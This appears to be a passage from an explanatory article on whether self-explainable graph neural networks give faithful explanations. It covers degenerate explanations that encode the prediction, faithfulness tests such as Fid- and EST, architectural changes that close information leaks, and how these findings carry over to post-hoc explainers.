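The same design could do well on one dataset and badly on another. SMGNN mostly highlighted background pixels in the digit images but emotional words in the sentences. GSAT highlighted the digits, but its perfect result on the sentences is less impressive because it selected every word.

The ordinary tests can be misleading, as two training runs show. In one red-blue run, DIR selected the violet node for one class and usually a single blue node for the other. Fid- rejected none of these explanations, while EST rejected 47%. In an SMGNN run, the explanations for one class consisted of the green and violet nodes. Fid- rejected none of them, while EST rejected 99%.

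These rates do not measure how common degenerate explanations are. In one GSAT run, EST rejected 59% of the explanations, which were roughly one red node for "red" and one blue node for "blue". These explanations omit most of what the network used, but the colours are relevant. The researchers also chose settings that favoured small explanations, such as limiting DIR to 1% of the nodes in the red-blue task instead of 50%. Weaker constraints on size may lead to fewer codes and more redundant explanations.

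*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) gave earlier evidence that self-explainable GNNs can be unfaithful. It compared the networks' explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. One network classified every test graph in BA-2Motifs correctly, but its explanations had a Fid- of 0.59 and a Fid+ of 0.01. Random subgraphs did better on both measures, scoring 0.50 on each. The network compared parts of the graph with learned examples, called prototypes. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when the method translates the prototypes into nodes and edges.

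### How information leaks from the complement

A code passes information through the choice of R. In many designs, information from the complement also reaches the classifier directly, because the boundary around R is incomplete. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues examined four changes that could close these leaks:

- **Hard scores** give everything outside the explanation a score of exactly zero. Many networks only reduce the strength of those messages. GSAT's training, for example, pushes unimportant parts towards a chosen baseline score, which was 0.7 in the 2026 MUTAG experiments, so they can still contribute 70% of their signal.
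- **Explanation readout** pools only the nodes in the explanation when it computes the final vector, or at least scales each node's vector by its importance. Ordinary pooling includes the complement.
- **Content features** give the classifier the original node features. Some classifiers instead receive vectors from the extractor, which already contain information from neighbours outside the explanation.
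- **Local aggregation** lets nodes exchange messages only with their neighbours. Some networks add a virtual node connected to every other node, which can carry information from the complement into the explanation.

They added these changes to six existing networks that lacked some of them. The table gives examples of accuracy and faithfulness, both as percentages. The faithfulness score is the one described earlier, which combines sufficiency and necessity. Motif2 is the artificial dataset from the earlier comparison of scores, and CMNIST consists of coloured digits.

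| Network and dataset | Change | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGE, blood–brain barrier | hard scores | 82 → 84 | 33 → 46 |
| GSAT, Motif2 | hard scores | 92 → 53 | 61 → 24 |
| CIGA, Motif2 | explanation readout | 46 → 45 | 38 → 54 |
| CIGA, CMNIST | content features | 23 → 13 | 36 → 49 |
| LECI, CMNIST | local aggregation | 26 → 46 | 48 → 57 |
| LECI, CMNIST | all but content features, which it already had | 26 → 75 | 48 → 61 |

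Explanation readout was the most dependable change. On the datasets where a small explanation made sense, it improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and made no difference in four. Hard scores helped RAGE on all four of its datasets, but they ruined GSAT's training on two, probably because gradient descent works poorly with scores of exactly zero.

The changes lowered faithfulness in 20 of 24 cases on two datasets, one of molecules and one of sentences. The original explanations for these datasets tended to give all parts of the graph similar scores, so forcing the classifier to rely on a small part may have discarded useful information. No network scored above 66 for faithfulness on any dataset, with or without the changes.

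Closing all four leaks would still allow the green-node code, because even if the classifier worked strictly from the selected node, the choice between two nodes would be enough to convey a two-class answer. The 2026 proof already assumes hard scores, and the networks in those experiments used explanation readout. Ruling out the code also requires an extractor that keeps selecting the same explanation when other parts of the graph change. In their 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues suggested making extractors more stable in this way.

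In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train for a related kind of stability by fine-tuning a network to select the same explanation when given only that explanation as input. They report better explanations on several measures without changing the architecture. This training would not rule out the green node, though, because the extractor selects it again when it is the only node left.

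Another approach is to hide which parts the extractor selected. *Hide&Seek* (2026), which works on ordinary features instead of graphs, replaces the unselected features with random values that are realistic given the selected ones. In the red-blue task, the equivalent would be to keep the green node and draw new red and blue nodes from typical graphs. The classifier would receive an ordinary graph containing both the green and the violet node, so its input would not show which one the extractor had chosen.

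The paper's argument that this prevents any leakage has a gap. It treats the selected features as fixed, but an extractor chooses them after seeing the input. Suppose the input is two coin flips, and the extractor selects the first coin if it shows heads and the second coin otherwise. If we then flip the unselected coin again, the first coin shows heads three-quarters of the time instead of half. The classifier's input no longer follows the original distribution, so the guarantee fails. For graphs, generating realistic surroundings for an arbitrary fragment would also be difficult.

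### What carries over to explainers applied after training

An ordinary GNN makes its prediction before an explainer such as GNNExplainer runs, so the GNN cannot use the explanation as a code. The four architectural changes don't apply, because this setup has no separate classifier to shield from the complement.

An explainer can still return the green node when an ordinary GNN has learned to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes. For a "red" prediction, keeping only the green node still gives "red", so an explainer that looks for the smallest sufficient subgraph might select it. But deleting the green node from the full graph doesn't change the prediction, so the necessity test correctly rejects it. The necessity test misses the green node only when the network uses it as a code.

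EST works on any GNN because it only runs the network on subgraphs. With an ordinary GNN, it would reject the green node for the same reason as before. But it must be able to delete nodes, because deleting only edges would never change the numbers of red and blue nodes, and every set of edges would pass. An edge explanation therefore cannot represent this rule.

The findings about the scores themselves also apply to ordinary GNNs, including the effect of different edits and the failure of Fid+ to penalise irrelevant edges. The rejection rates apply only to self-explainable GNNs on graph classification, because the benchmark tested nothing else. Azzolin and colleagues argue that the same failure can occur in node classification, for example when a network must decide whether each node has more red or blue neighbours. In a May 2026 talk, they also said their insights extend to graph transformers,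 which use attention to process graphs, and to graph foundation models, which are trained for use on many tasks, but their slides included no experiments on either.
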